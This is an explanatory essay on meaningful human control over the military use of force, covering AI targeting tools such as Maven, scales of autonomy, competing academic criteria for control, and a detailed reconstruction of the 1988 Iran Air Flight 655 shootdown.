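# Human control over the use of force: why an operator's approval does not guarantee real control

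## Where people stand in a decision to use force

Human control over the use of force is people's ability to determine whether, when and against whom a weapon strikes. Armed forces have been handing parts of that decision to machines since at least the 1960s, and software now does much of the target-finding. In most of these systems, a person must still approve an attack or can stop it, but whether that person really controls the outcome is contested. Police use of force raises the same question, but researchers have studied it less in these terms.

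The Pentagon has publicly demonstrated how an analyst can order an attack using the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI targeting software. A computer-vision model finds a vehicle in drone video on the analyst's screen and puts a yellow box around it. The analyst selects the box, compares the aircraft within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike, chooses one, orders the attack and watches the result on the same screen. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes this sequence.

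Operators can have very little time for each decision. In the US Scarlet Dragon exercises, twenty soldiers using Maven handled a targeting workload that had taken about 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The next goal was 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*. If twenty people shared that load evenly, each would have 72 seconds per decision to check the target and do everything else required. The record of each strike would still correctly show that a human decided. In September 2026, witnesses told the US Congress that this kind of human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

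### The steps of targeting

An operator's approval comes late in a longer sequence. Someone or something must first detect an object, identify it, and select it as a target. The strike follows approval, and an assessment of its effects then informs the next round. Machines now do some of the work at nearly every step.

Machines were already detecting targets in the Battle of Britain, when radar picked up aircraft and headquarters staff still filtered the reports, plotted them and passed them to the fighter squadrons. Today the problem is the volume of data. US forces in Iraq and Afghanistan had more cameras recording than analysts to watch the footage, and in 2024 the Maven installation at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Small drones carry similar software. Martyshchenko (2026), writing in Ukrainian for Radio Svoboda, quotes an enthusiastic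 account of an AI that detects a target from a kilometre away, when the pilot may not see it at all, and marks it with a small square.

Identification means deciding that a detected object is a missile launcher and not a lorry. Maven's models label what they find, and human analysts remain responsible for checking the labels. Maven now also helps select targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that in the air campaign that began on 28 February 2026, US commanders could have Maven list targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. The software also proposed a unit, a direction of attack and a munition for the strike. Afterwards it could review the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

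Approval is the step that has stayed with people, at least formally. Klare writes that officers "supposedly" review every target before anyone issues a strike order. After three weeks, the Iran campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to a CSIS figure reported by Al-Monitor (2026). That is one target every three to five minutes around the clock.

This step requires a good deal of judgement. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, lists what militaries mean by "control". The list includes gathering intelligence, analysing the context, identifying the target, weighing proportionality and deciding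 to attack. An approver who gets a finished proposal has to make the legal judgements using facts that software has largely assembled.

### Three kinds of system

Public debate often treats three kinds of system as if they were the same. They are easiest to tell apart by what happens to the approval step in each.

Once someone has activated an autonomous weapon system, it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. This is in substance the US Department of Defense's definition, and the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch use similar ones. British doctrine has set a much higher bar, reserving "autonomous" for systems that understand "higher level intent and direction". Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, object that no existing or foreseeable weapon does this, so the British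 definition postpones the whole problem indefinitely. They consider the American definition too broad, since it covers missile defences that hardly anyone objects to and arguably even landmines, but they prefer it as a starting point because it covers weapons that exist.

Air defence systems with automatic modes track and shoot down incoming missiles, aircraft or shells. They are automated for speed. After Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with low-flying missiles in 1967, naval planners worried that human crews could not react in time, and the United States developed the Phalanx, a ship-mounted gun that can track and engage targets automatically. Some 89 states now operate air defence systems of some type. In automatic mode, such a system can detect a target and fire on it while an operator supervises, but the operator often has only a couple of seconds to react, as Bode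 (2025) points out in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*. Under the US definition, a Phalanx in that mode is an autonomous weapon.

There are still reasons to treat air defence separately. These systems mostly protect a ship, a base or a city against objects in the air, and they have been used for decades. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore regard the purely defensive ones as less troubling. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, studied 28 air defence systems and reached the opposite conclusion. They argue that because these systems caused little concern, their use set a low standard for the human operator's role. The history of accidents gives some support to this second view.

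Bode and Watts also distinguish automated functions, which run through a fixed sequence of actions, from autonomous ones, in which sensor readings determine which of several actions follows. A robot vacuum cleaner is autonomous in this sense, though it is not intelligent. Both kinds of function make a system more complex and harder for its operator to follow, so the distinction matters less to the operator than it might seem.

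The third kind, an AI decision support system, analyses data and proposes targets or courses of action to people who make the formal decision. It does not fire weapons itself. Examples include Maven and two Israeli systems, Lavender and Gospel, which classify people and objects as possible targets. Definitions of autonomous weapons exclude such software because a person decides whether to act on its proposals. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) therefore treats decision support on its own and leaves autonomous weapons to the separate treaty the organisation wants. But decision support and autonomous weapons can raise much the same concern if the person contributes little to the decision.

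Some weapons are hard to classify because they can work with or without a person choosing the target. Many loitering munitions, which are expendable drones that hover over an area and then dive into a target, are like this. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used one, the Turkish Kargu-2, to attack militias in March 2020 without human supervision. The manufacturer, STM, replied that an operator fully performs the drone's missions. Bode notes that STM had advertised "both autonomous and manual modes" before the UN report came out. An outsider could not tell from examining the drone which mode its users had switched on.

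### Five levels of human control

A finer scale helps with cases like this. The most often cited one comes from Noel Sharkey, a robotics professor who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaigning group of experts. He adapted it from engineering research on how people supervise machinery. The wording below follows Sharkey's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), and the examples come from several authors.

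1. A human deliberates about a target before initiating any attack. The crew of a remotely piloted Reaper drone, who keep manual control of targeting, can work at this level. Sharkey asks for more than a hand on the trigger, however. The person must know the target area at the time of the attack, be able to notice changes since the planning stage, and have time to think and a means of calling the attack off.
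2. A program provides a list of targets and a human chooses which to attack. The ranked lists that Maven produced in the Iran campaign fit this description. Sharkey thinks level 2 could be acceptable if people really deliberate over the list, and singles out ranked lists as a hazard, because a busy operator will tend to take whatever is at the top.
3. A program selects a target and a human must approve it before the attack. The engineer M. L. Cummings tested an arrangement of this type with an interface for supervising Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight, and found that operators became significantly less accurate when the computer's recommendation was wrong.
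4. A program selects a target and a human has a restricted time to veto it. The French Crotale air defence system gives its operator a short period in which to override the software's choice of sensor, a limited power of the same sort. Sharkey's own example is the US Army's Patriot missile system, which shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the Iraq war, killing three airmen. Sharkey dates this to 2004; it happened in 2003.
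5. A program selects a target and initiates the attack without human involvement. Israel's Harpy NG can circle for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars to destroy, with no one intervening after activation. A more recent case comes from Ukraine. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reported that Ukrainian investigators had found a small Nvidia computer in the drone's wreckage, with the object-recognition code unencrypted and still readable.

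Sharkey calls level 1 the ideal and rejects levels 3, 4 and 5 outright. Amoroso and Tamburrini adopt the scale with small changes but are less strict about which levels a weapon may operate at, and in what surroundings. They would make levels 1 and 2 the default and let states agree on exceptions. Approval at level 3 might be enough for targets that people had already chosen at the planning stage, and a veto at level 4 might be enough for defences that shoot only at objects such as incoming shells.

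A level describes how a weapon is used, so the same weapon can be used at several levels. An earlier version of the British Brimstone missile could only search for targets by itself, inside an area that an operator had marked out. This did not fit the rules of engagement for Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force asked for a modification to let a person pick the target with a laser. An analyst using Maven is also hard to assign to a single level. Choosing among ten yellow boxes on the screen is something like level 2, while confirming the only box is closer to level 3, although the software and the job title are the same.

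Officials and journalists more often speak of a "loop". The image goes back to the US Air Force officer John Boyd, who described combat decisions as a repeating cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. In common usage, a person is in the loop if the system needs that person's action before it attacks, and on the loop if the system attacks unless the person stops it. The person is in the loop at levels 1 to 3, on the loop at level 4, and out of the loop at level 5.

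Labels differ at level 3. Bode and Watts call it "on the loop" because people take an active part in choosing the target at levels 1 and 2, but at level 3 they react to one that the machine has put forward. They add that when an air defence system runs at machine speed, the approval it requires can shrink to a veto with a time limit, which is level 4. This is a fair point about how such systems work, but their label builds a judgement about the quality of control into a term that most people use only for the arrangement. From here on, "in the loop" has its common meaning and does not indicate how well the person can judge. *Losing control of our humanity*, from the Catalan peace institute ICIP, likewise warns that "in the loop" in official promises could mean pressing a button to start an attack, or even programming a weapon for its mission.

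### The origin of "meaningful human control"

In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, assured Parliament that the operation of weapons systems would "always be under human control". But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described letting an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors, without asking a human, as "only a small technical step", and held that this would be entirely legal if the system could assess the legal principles properly. Dissatisfaction with assurances like Lord Astor's produced the phrase "meaningful human control", which now dominates the debate.

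The following month Article 36, a British organisation that works on legal limits to weapons, took up the mismatch in *Killer Robots* (2013). The organisation pointed out that somebody always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, even for a fully autonomous weapon, so a commitment to "human control" alone excludes almost nothing. It asked the government to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks and listed some initial requirements: adequate information, a positive action by an operator, and people who are accountable for the result. Article 36 (2015) later said more plainly that control must be more than a person pressing a button when a computer gives the instruction.

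The phrase quickly gained support among governments. At a May 2014 meeting of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty that became the main forum for the issue, many states welcomed it as a basis for discussion, while others wanted further work on it. UNIDIR attributed the phrase's appeal partly to its simplicity, since diplomats could use it without technical knowledge or predictions about where robotics would go. Unlike talk of loops, it also drew attention to the quality of the control. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that it lets states set aside the persistent argument over what counts as autonomous and discuss what people should be doing.

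The phrase's vagueness also helped. Roff and Moyes explained in *Meaningful Human Control*, a 2016 briefing paper, that the details had been left open to encourage discussion and agreement. But this meant people could agree on the words while meaning different things. UNIDIR had already noticed in 2014 that speakers were dropping "over individual attacks" from the end of the phrase, which left unclear whether they meant control over a single attack, a whole weapon system, or only its functions of selecting and attacking targets. Some thought the phrase required a person to make every critical decision. Others thought careful design and reliable, predictable behaviour could provide enough control without anyone in the loop for each attack.

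## Formal control and good control: what separates them

People debating "meaningful human control" often confuse a person's formal role in an attack with their actual influence on it. A person has formal control if an attack requires their approval or they have the power to stop it, whatever they know or can do in practice. The quality of that control is how much the outcome depends on their informed, timely judgement. It is high when they would notice a good reason to decide differently and their decision would change the attack. Control is nominal when a person has formal control but cannot, or does not, use informed judgement to influence the outcome.

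Boardman and McNeish report in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* that nominal control has also come up in the UN expert group on autonomous weapons. The worry there is that militaries will include people mainly to satisfy a policy, or to act as a "moral crumple zone". Like the part of a car that absorbs a crash, such a person takes the blame for something they had little power to affect.

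Good control can still produce a terrible result, because "good" here describes the link between a person's judgement and the outcome, not the outcome itself. Suppose a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law of armed conflict and uses it anyway, for an unlawful attack. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count this as controlled in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), because the commander understands the weapon and it does what the commander wants.

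### The argument

The case against treating approval as proof of control has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A person controls an attack only if its outcome depends on that person's judgement.
2. For the outcome to depend on a person's judgement, the person needs knowledge, time and the ability to act otherwise.
3. A person can hold the approval step without having all of these.
4. So holding the approval step does not establish control.

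The conclusion follows if the premises are true. It is modest because it does not settle how many approvers have control or whether removing them would make things worse.

The first premise is that control means the outcome depends on a person's judgement. A weaker definition requires only that the outcome depend on what the person does. Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss a definition of this type by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, under which someone controls an outcome if there is an order they can give such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome occurs if they give it and does not occur if they don't. This rules out flukes but ignores why the person gives the order, so an officer who decides on strikes by tossing a coin would count as having control.

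In everyday speech, we might well say that this officer controls the strikes. The officer would certainly be answerable for them, having chosen to rely on the coin. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven distinguish causal control, which a person acting under a potent drug or a phobia can still have, from the rational control that grounds moral responsibility. Premise 1 concerns rational control. That seems the right choice here, because an electrical relay could replace a button press, so the point of including a person is to get their judgement about, for example, whether civilians are present.

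A harder problem is that several people often share the judgement. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) describes a pilot sent to bomb a fixed target that commanders, lawyers and staff have already examined. The pilot did not choose the target and may know little about it, yet people did control the attack. "The controller" in premise 1 can therefore be a group. But this justifies a poorly informed person's approval only if somebody else actually made the judgement, and when software has produced the proposal, nobody may have done so.

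**Premise 2: knowledge, time and the ability to act otherwise.** Critics can fairly say that some versions of this premise demand too much. In 2014, for instance, Sharkey's campaign group asked for "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a way to call off the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre reply that people have fought without such awareness since at least the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. They ask only for enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether the attack is lawful.

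How much time a person needs to exercise control depends on how much they still have to decide. Soldiers entering a room may have fractions of a second to tell a civilian from a combatant, and a fighter pilot may have only seconds to fire. Horowitz and Scharre still regard both as in control, partly because trained people know how their weapons behave and because their commanders had longer to deliberate.

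The ability to act otherwise is the condition philosophers have disputed most. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who deny that a responsible person must have had real alternatives. They require only that the process leading to the action would respond to good reasons in a broad range of circumstances. A reviewer might check a target carefully and approve it, unaware that the "reject" button has come unplugged. The reviewer may well be responsible for the approval, but did not control the strike, because it would have gone ahead whatever the reviewer concluded. The condition therefore belongs in an argument about control, though it would be easier to dispute in an argument about blame.

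Heller (2023) objects more broadly that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an imaginary human who perceives accurately, reasons well and is immune to negative emotions. Real soldiers in danger are nothing like this, and Heller expects autonomous weapons eventually to comply with the law of armed conflict better than soldiers do. This is a good reason to set the conditions at a level that ordinary people can reach. Roff and Moyes similarly want interfaces designed for "the practical user" and not for an ideal one in a laboratory. If machines did follow the law better than soldiers, we might have less reason to want human control, but a person who approved their targets without understanding them would have no more control than before.

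**The third premise is that a person can approve an attack without meeting these conditions.** This only has to be possible for the argument to hold, and it clearly is. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that someone in the loop may lack information or options, or may be able to influence only a minor part of what leads to the attack. How often this happens is an empirical question, and the answer depends on training, workload and equipment design.

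### Four test cases

Horowitz and Scharre describe a person who sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light comes on, firing a weapon with each press. They trace the example to the philosopher Peter Asaro and to Article 36, and use it to show what "meaningful" control is supposed to exclude. Roff and Moyes similarly argue that pressing "fire" when a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not control in a substantive sense.

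The operator may have plenty of time and be free not to press the button, but lacks the knowledge to decide when to press it and when not to. A fighter pilot attacking an aircraft beyond visual range also relies entirely on data from sensors and computers. But according to Horowitz and Scharre, the pilot combines this data with other knowledge of the weapon, the possible targets and the overall situation, and then makes a judgement.

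Suppose a reviewer receives fifty proposed targets in a shift and approves them all without opening the files, and every target happens to be lawful. The reviewer had time, had access to the information and could have refused, but never learned enough to judge the targets.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which explains why the perfect record doesn't help. In one of their examples, you see Federer serving for the match in a Wimbledon final, switch off the television and conclude that he has won. In fact, rain has stopped play and the broadcaster is showing last year's final. Federer then wins the real match. Your belief is true and based on good evidence, but you would believe the same if he had lost, so you don't know that he won. Likewise, the lucky reviewer would have approved the target even if it had been a school.

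A machine can also be right by luck. The same paper describes an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error, but did so by detecting the snow in the background of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. If a targeting program has a similar flaw, a reviewer who approves everything will approve its first mistake too.

A careful reviewer who received the same fifty proposals would also have approved all fifty. Because both reviewers would have the same approval rate, any measure of the quality of control has to include how reviewers respond to wrong proposals.

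Suppose a reviewer understands the software, has studied the target for an hour and thinks the strike is unlawful, but approves it because a superior has made it clear that refusing will end the reviewer's career. The reviewer has enough knowledge and time, and can still physically press "reject", but the threat has badly damaged, if not removed, their ability to act otherwise.

Fischer and Ravizza include coercive threats among the things that can excuse a person. How much control a threat removes depends on what the reviewer would do in other cases. A reviewer who would approve any strike under the threat contributes nothing to the outcome, but one who would approve a strike on a warehouse that is a doubtful target and still refuse to bomb a hospital keeps some control in the worst cases.

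A superior officer who punishes every refusal may have more control over which strikes happen than the reviewers who formally approve them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recall a similar case from philosophy, in which a captain tells a man called Jim to choose one prisoner to be shot, or else all of them will be. The philosopher Frances Kamm traces the responsibility to the captain, who set up the choice.

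A commander activates a gun that may fire only at incoming shells, within a set distance of the base and for the next two hours. The commander then watches the screen, ready to switch the gun off. The commander does not know about each target before the gun fires, and often lacks the time to stop a particular shot, but did have knowledge, time and alternatives when setting the limits.

The commander's control is therefore only as good as the forecast used to set the limits. Roff and Moyes explain that such forecasts get worse when the weapon is less predictable, the environment is more complex, or the weapon operates over a wider area or for longer. The effects of shelling a base for two hours are fairly easy to anticipate. Amoroso and Tamburrini contrast this with Israel's Harpy NG, which can search for radars for nine hours. In that time an enemy can move a mobile radar next to a school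 or a hospital, making limits that looked safe at launch unsafe.

### Four sets of criteria

Bode and Watts focus on the person operating the weapon in a specific attack. They draw three conditions from a study of failures in air defence. The operator must have a functional understanding of how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses, a sufficient understanding of the situation, and the capacity to scrutinise the machine's targeting decisions instead of over-trusting them. Operators should also be able to abort the use of force. Bode and Watts want international law to treat the three conditions as hard limits on the development of weapons.

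Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven assess the whole arrangement of people and machines. Their "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If children are at the target and their presence would change what the humans want done, the system's behaviour must change too. Their "tracing" condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand what it does and understands that others may rightly hold them to account for it.

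Tracing can fail even when everyone means well. A weapon's programmers may know its limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No single person then has both the necessary understanding and the sense of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that such a weapon is outside meaningful human control.

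Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that human control is meaningful only if people fill all of three roles. As a "fail-safe actor", the person prevents a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians or excessive harm. This role matters because machines make mistakes that people would easily catch. In tests designed to fool them, image-recognition systems have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. As an "accountability attractor", the person has enough knowledge and intent for a court to assign criminal responsibility. As a "moral agency enactor", the person ensures that a moral agent, not a machine, makes life-and-death decisions.

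A NATO research group adopted a working description under which people have control if they can make informed choices in time to influence an AI-based system, either to produce an effect they want or to prevent one they don't. Boardman and McNeish, who work at the British defence science laboratory, build on this description. An earlier NATO team had split control into six dimensions: freedom of choice, the ability to affect the system's behaviour, time, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and the ability to predict what it will do.

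None of these authors gives a verdict on all four cases. The table applies their criteria to them.

| Is there meaningful control? | Three conditions and the power to abort | Tracking and tracing | Three human roles | Timely, informed choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-bulb operator | No | Not by the operator, possibly by someone else | No | No |
| Lucky reviewer | Unclear: could scrutinise, but does not | Only if the machine is reliable for the right reasons and someone understands it | No: would not catch an error | Yes, read literally |
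| Threatened reviewer | Yes, unless the threat cancels the power to abort | Possibly, by the superior | No: would not stop a wrongful strike | Doubtful: little freedom of choice |
| Watching commander | Doubtful: limits cannot replace scrutiny | Yes, if the weapon suits the conditions and the commander understands it | Yes against shells, not by default against people | Yes, if the limits cover what could go wrong |

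The lucky reviewer meets some of the criteria but not others, because some concern only what a person is able to do. This reviewer has the files to hand and time to read them, and so has the ability to make informed choices, which is all that the NATO wording requires. The reviewer also has the "capacity to scrutinise", although Bode and Watts's warning against over-trust suggests that they would want to exclude such a case. The reviewer does not fulfil the fail-safe role, because someone who never looks will never catch a mistake. Criteria based on ability are useful for designing a system, since an armed force can guarantee its reviewers the opportunity to think. But reviewers may not use that opportunity, so determining whether a particular attack was under control requires finding out what the reviewer actually did.

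Only the NATO dimensions explicitly mention freedom of choice, which the threatened reviewer lacks. Bode and Watts probably leave it out because the main problem for the operators they studied was too little time and understanding, not pressure to approve. Pressure could be the main problem for people who review targets inside a military hierarchy.

Tracking and tracing produce unusual results because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven let anyone in the chain supply the control. Their account is therefore useful for identifying the superior behind the threatened reviewer. It is less useful for judging an approval step, because a weapon could meet both conditions even if the person approving its attacks contributed nothing to the control. Bode and Watts's conditions are better suited to that narrower task.

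The most serious disagreement is over whether a commander who watches a weapon operate and can stop it has real control. Horowitz and Scharre note that at least 30 countries have defensive systems that work this way, and they consider the control adequate because people set the rules of engagement, decide when to activate the system and can turn it off. An essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law likewise holds that meaningful human control was never an argument for direct physical control over weapons. Bode and Watts accept that limits on where and when a weapon operates can help, but insist that these limits should not outweigh the operator's part in the decision. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept a mere veto for defences against shells, but warn that with ever faster offensive weapons a veto would leave "only the illusion of meaningful human control".

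Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take a position between these. They discuss Mark Roorda's argument that proper NATO targeting procedures can keep a weapon under control even with no operator involved at the attack stage. They agree that a controller need not be close to the attack in space or time, but doubt that commanders currently understand these weapons well enough. Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the Yugoslavia tribunal, has listed six matters that a general would have to consider before using such a weapon, including the possible presence of civilians, whether staff could deactivate it immediately and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. A commander may still be unable to assess these matters even if a procedure requires it.

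Roff and Moyes would ask whether the two hours of firing count as one attack. They read the law as requiring human judgement over each attack, at the tactical level, so a weapon may not start a new attack without a human order. But an attack can involve several uses of force against several objects, and the law does not specify how far apart these may be or how long the attack may last. Two hours of defending one base could plausibly be a single attack, but nine hours of searching a region is much harder to describe that way.

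### Vagueness and thresholds

Disagreements like these add to the complaint that "meaningful" is too vague to use. Horowitz and Scharre warned in 2015 that without a clear definition the phrase could become an "empty platitude" and could make governments think they had settled questions that were still open. Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* finds no agreement on the threshold for such control or what would meet it. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, still find no universally accepted definition, and Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, thinks attempts to apply the idea have been diverging.

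Proponents of "meaningful human control" deliberately left the details open, and Article 36 (2016) says it has always presented the term as an approach for structuring debate. The phrase alone is therefore not enough to settle a disputed case.

The law of war already depends on words that, like "meaningful", have no exact threshold. It forbids "excessive" civilian harm without giving a number, and lawyers still use the rule because some cases fall clearly on one side or the other. Similarly, the light-bulb operator clearly lacks meaningful control. Roff and Moyes point out that dropping "meaningful" and demanding compliance with the law instead would not help, because the law's own terms, including "attack", are open to reinterpretation.

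Writers also agree on the details more than their dispute over the word suggests. Cook's *Taming Killer Robots* proposes a test with three factors: time, geography and discernment. Kwik's *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022) lists three ways a controller's awareness can fail: ignorance of the system, lack of situational awareness, and automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking it. These failures match Bode and Watts's three conditions almost exactly, although Kwik drew on the wider literature and Bode and Watts studied air defence accidents.

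How much of each condition is enough remains unclear. Boardman and McNeish stress that the NATO dimensions are matters of degree, so there is no natural point at which nominal control becomes real. But more of one condition does not make up for the absence of another. Even a full day to decide would not help the light-bulb operator. A sensible standard would therefore set a minimum for each condition rather than an average across them.

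Someone has to choose those minimums. Roff and Moyes call the choice political, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that their own tracking condition needs a threshold for how reliably a system must respond to the facts. Horowitz and Scharre argue that a definition that excludes weapons now used without controversy is impractical and unlikely to win support. Bode and Watts think this same uncontroversial use is how standards fell. Both arguments have merit, but a long period without objections is weak evidence that control is adequate, because the lucky reviewer would also attract no objections until the first bad target appeared.

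The threshold should also depend on how much harm a mistake could do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make a similar point about service robots, which they say should respond more closely to signs of distress in a hospital than in a shop. Two minutes of review per target might meet a reasonable standard for radar stations in an empty desert but fall well short for houses in a city.

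## Understanding the situation and the system

Two of Bode and Watts's conditions for control are the operator's functional understanding of the machine and situational awareness, which is knowledge of what is happening outside it. Someone can have either without the other. An engineer may know every weakness of a radar system but not know that an airliner is due. A lookout may see the airliner clearly without knowing that the system sometimes labels aircraft as missiles, which was one of the Patriot system's problems in 2003.

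The standard definition of situational awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley set out in 1995, has three levels: perceiving the relevant things in the surroundings, understanding what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future. Each level depends on the one before it, but a person can get the first right and still fail at the third. In May 1987, for example, the US frigate *Stark* observed an Iraqi fighter over the Persian Gulf for an hour, and its captain decided not to engage. The fighter then hit the ship with two missiles, killing 37 sailors.

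### Iran Air Flight 655

The attack on the *Stark* led the US Navy to give its captains in the Gulf more freedom to fire first. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, an air defence system that tracks many targets at once, but people identified the aircraft and decided to fire.

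The most detailed official account is the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). Rear Admiral William Fogarty wrote it within a month of the shootdown, and two higher-ranking officers added comments. Fogarty had the ship's data tapes, which recorded second by second the data Aegis had on the aircraft, so the report can compare what the crew believed with what their consoles showed.

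The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airport, and intelligence had warned of trouble over the 4 July weekend. The *Vincennes* was also in a gun battle with Iranian small boats. One of its guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots made the ship heel sharply. The airliner took off during the battle, 27 minutes late.

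| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47–06:48 | Aircraft 47 nautical miles away at 900 feet, then climbing | Began tracking it; one operator checked the airline schedule |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | Reported a transponder code linked to Iranian F-14s |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Announced that the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away; one officer suggested a commercial flight |
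| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | Kept sending warnings; the captain held fire |
| 06:53 | 15 miles, 11,400 feet | Began calling out range and altitude, and soon reported a descent |
| 06:54:05 | 12 miles, about 12,400 feet | The captain turned the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | Two missiles hit the aircraft |

Bode and Watts write that the decision to fire came four minutes after the first radar contact. According to the tapes, it came about seven minutes after. The captain, Will Rogers, had closer to four minutes, because he first heard of the aircraft as a possible threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. He spent much of that time dealing with the boats.

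The first serious mistake was misidentifying the airliner. Aircraft carry transponders, which answer radio queries with a code. The airliner sent only a "Mode III" code, which any aircraft can use, but one operator's indicator briefly showed a "Mode II" code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty found that the operator had selected the airliner as it left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on the screen moved with the aircraft, but the equipment kept reading replies from around the airport because the operator had to move the reading area by hand. A military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the Mode II code.

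The operator lacked functional understanding, or at least failed to apply it under pressure. The indicator had picked up a real signal, but the operator attributed it to the wrong aircraft. The main Aegis system attached a code to a track only after matching the two, and it never held a Mode II code for the flight.

The second mistake concerned altitude. The airliner climbed steadily until the missiles hit it, and the altitude reports that reached Rogers were correct until the plane was about 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who was by now certain it was an F-14, began reporting, and eventually shouting, that it was descending, although his own console would have shown it climbing steadily.

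Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new information to fit what they expect. Fogarty also offered a simpler explanation, that the coordinator may have called out only the range or mixed up range and altitude. In a noisy room, listeners could easily mistake ranges of 11, 10 and 9 miles for a falling altitude in thousands of feet.

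Nobody caught the error. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats could have checked the altitude on the console in front of him, but he passed the report on because he trusted the people who made it. Rogers was following the battle on large screens that could not show live altitude. Some of the crew's memories were also wrong. One supervisor remembered the aircraft being at 7,800 feet when it was six miles away. Fogarty traced that figure to a reading taken 33 seconds after the missiles struck, when the airliner was falling into the sea.

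A third explanation involves the numbers that ships use to label aircraft. The *Vincennes* first labelled the airliner 4474. Another American ship, the frigate USS *Sides*, labelled it 4131, and Aegis automatically adopted that number. According to Bode and Watts, Rogers did not know about the change, and the old number went to a US Navy attack aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who then called up 4474 would have seen that aircraft's data instead of the airliner's.

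The tapes give this some support. At 06:52 an operator called up track number 4474 for five seconds, when it belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. The airliner never reached 400 knots in the recorded approach, yet the *Vincennes* later reported its speed as 445. The similar speeds may be a coincidence, and one five-second look would not explain the repeated reports of a descent. The US Department of Defense investigation concluded that no mix-up of tracks had occurred, because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. But that does not rule out that someone used the old number.

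### What USS *Sides* saw

The *Sides* was about 18 miles to the east and shared track data with the *Vincennes* over a radio link. It did not have Aegis and held fire. Bode and Watts report that its captain thought the aircraft "simply had not behaved like a combat aircraft". One crew member thought it was a flight carrying pilgrims to Mecca and recalled telling the officer in charge of weapons, who did not remember hearing this. In the last minute there was shouting in the control room about a commercial aircraft.

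The comparison shows that the available data allowed a better interpretation, but it is less useful for judging the two crews. The airliner was flying towards the *Vincennes* and across the path of the *Sides*, which was not in the gun battle. The crew of the *Sides* also assessed whether the aircraft threatened their own ship, which is easier than identifying it. Early on, they had even locked a fire-control radar onto the airliner.

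The senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably did not settle the decision, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still attack. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Fogarty wrote that if Rogers had relied only on the Aegis data, he "might not have engaged". Crowe is right that several worrying facts would have remained even with a correct altitude, including the F-14 label and the unanswered warnings. But those two were weaker evidence than they seemed, because the label was wrong and Fogarty thought the pilot, busy with take-off and air traffic control, was probably not listening to the distress frequency.

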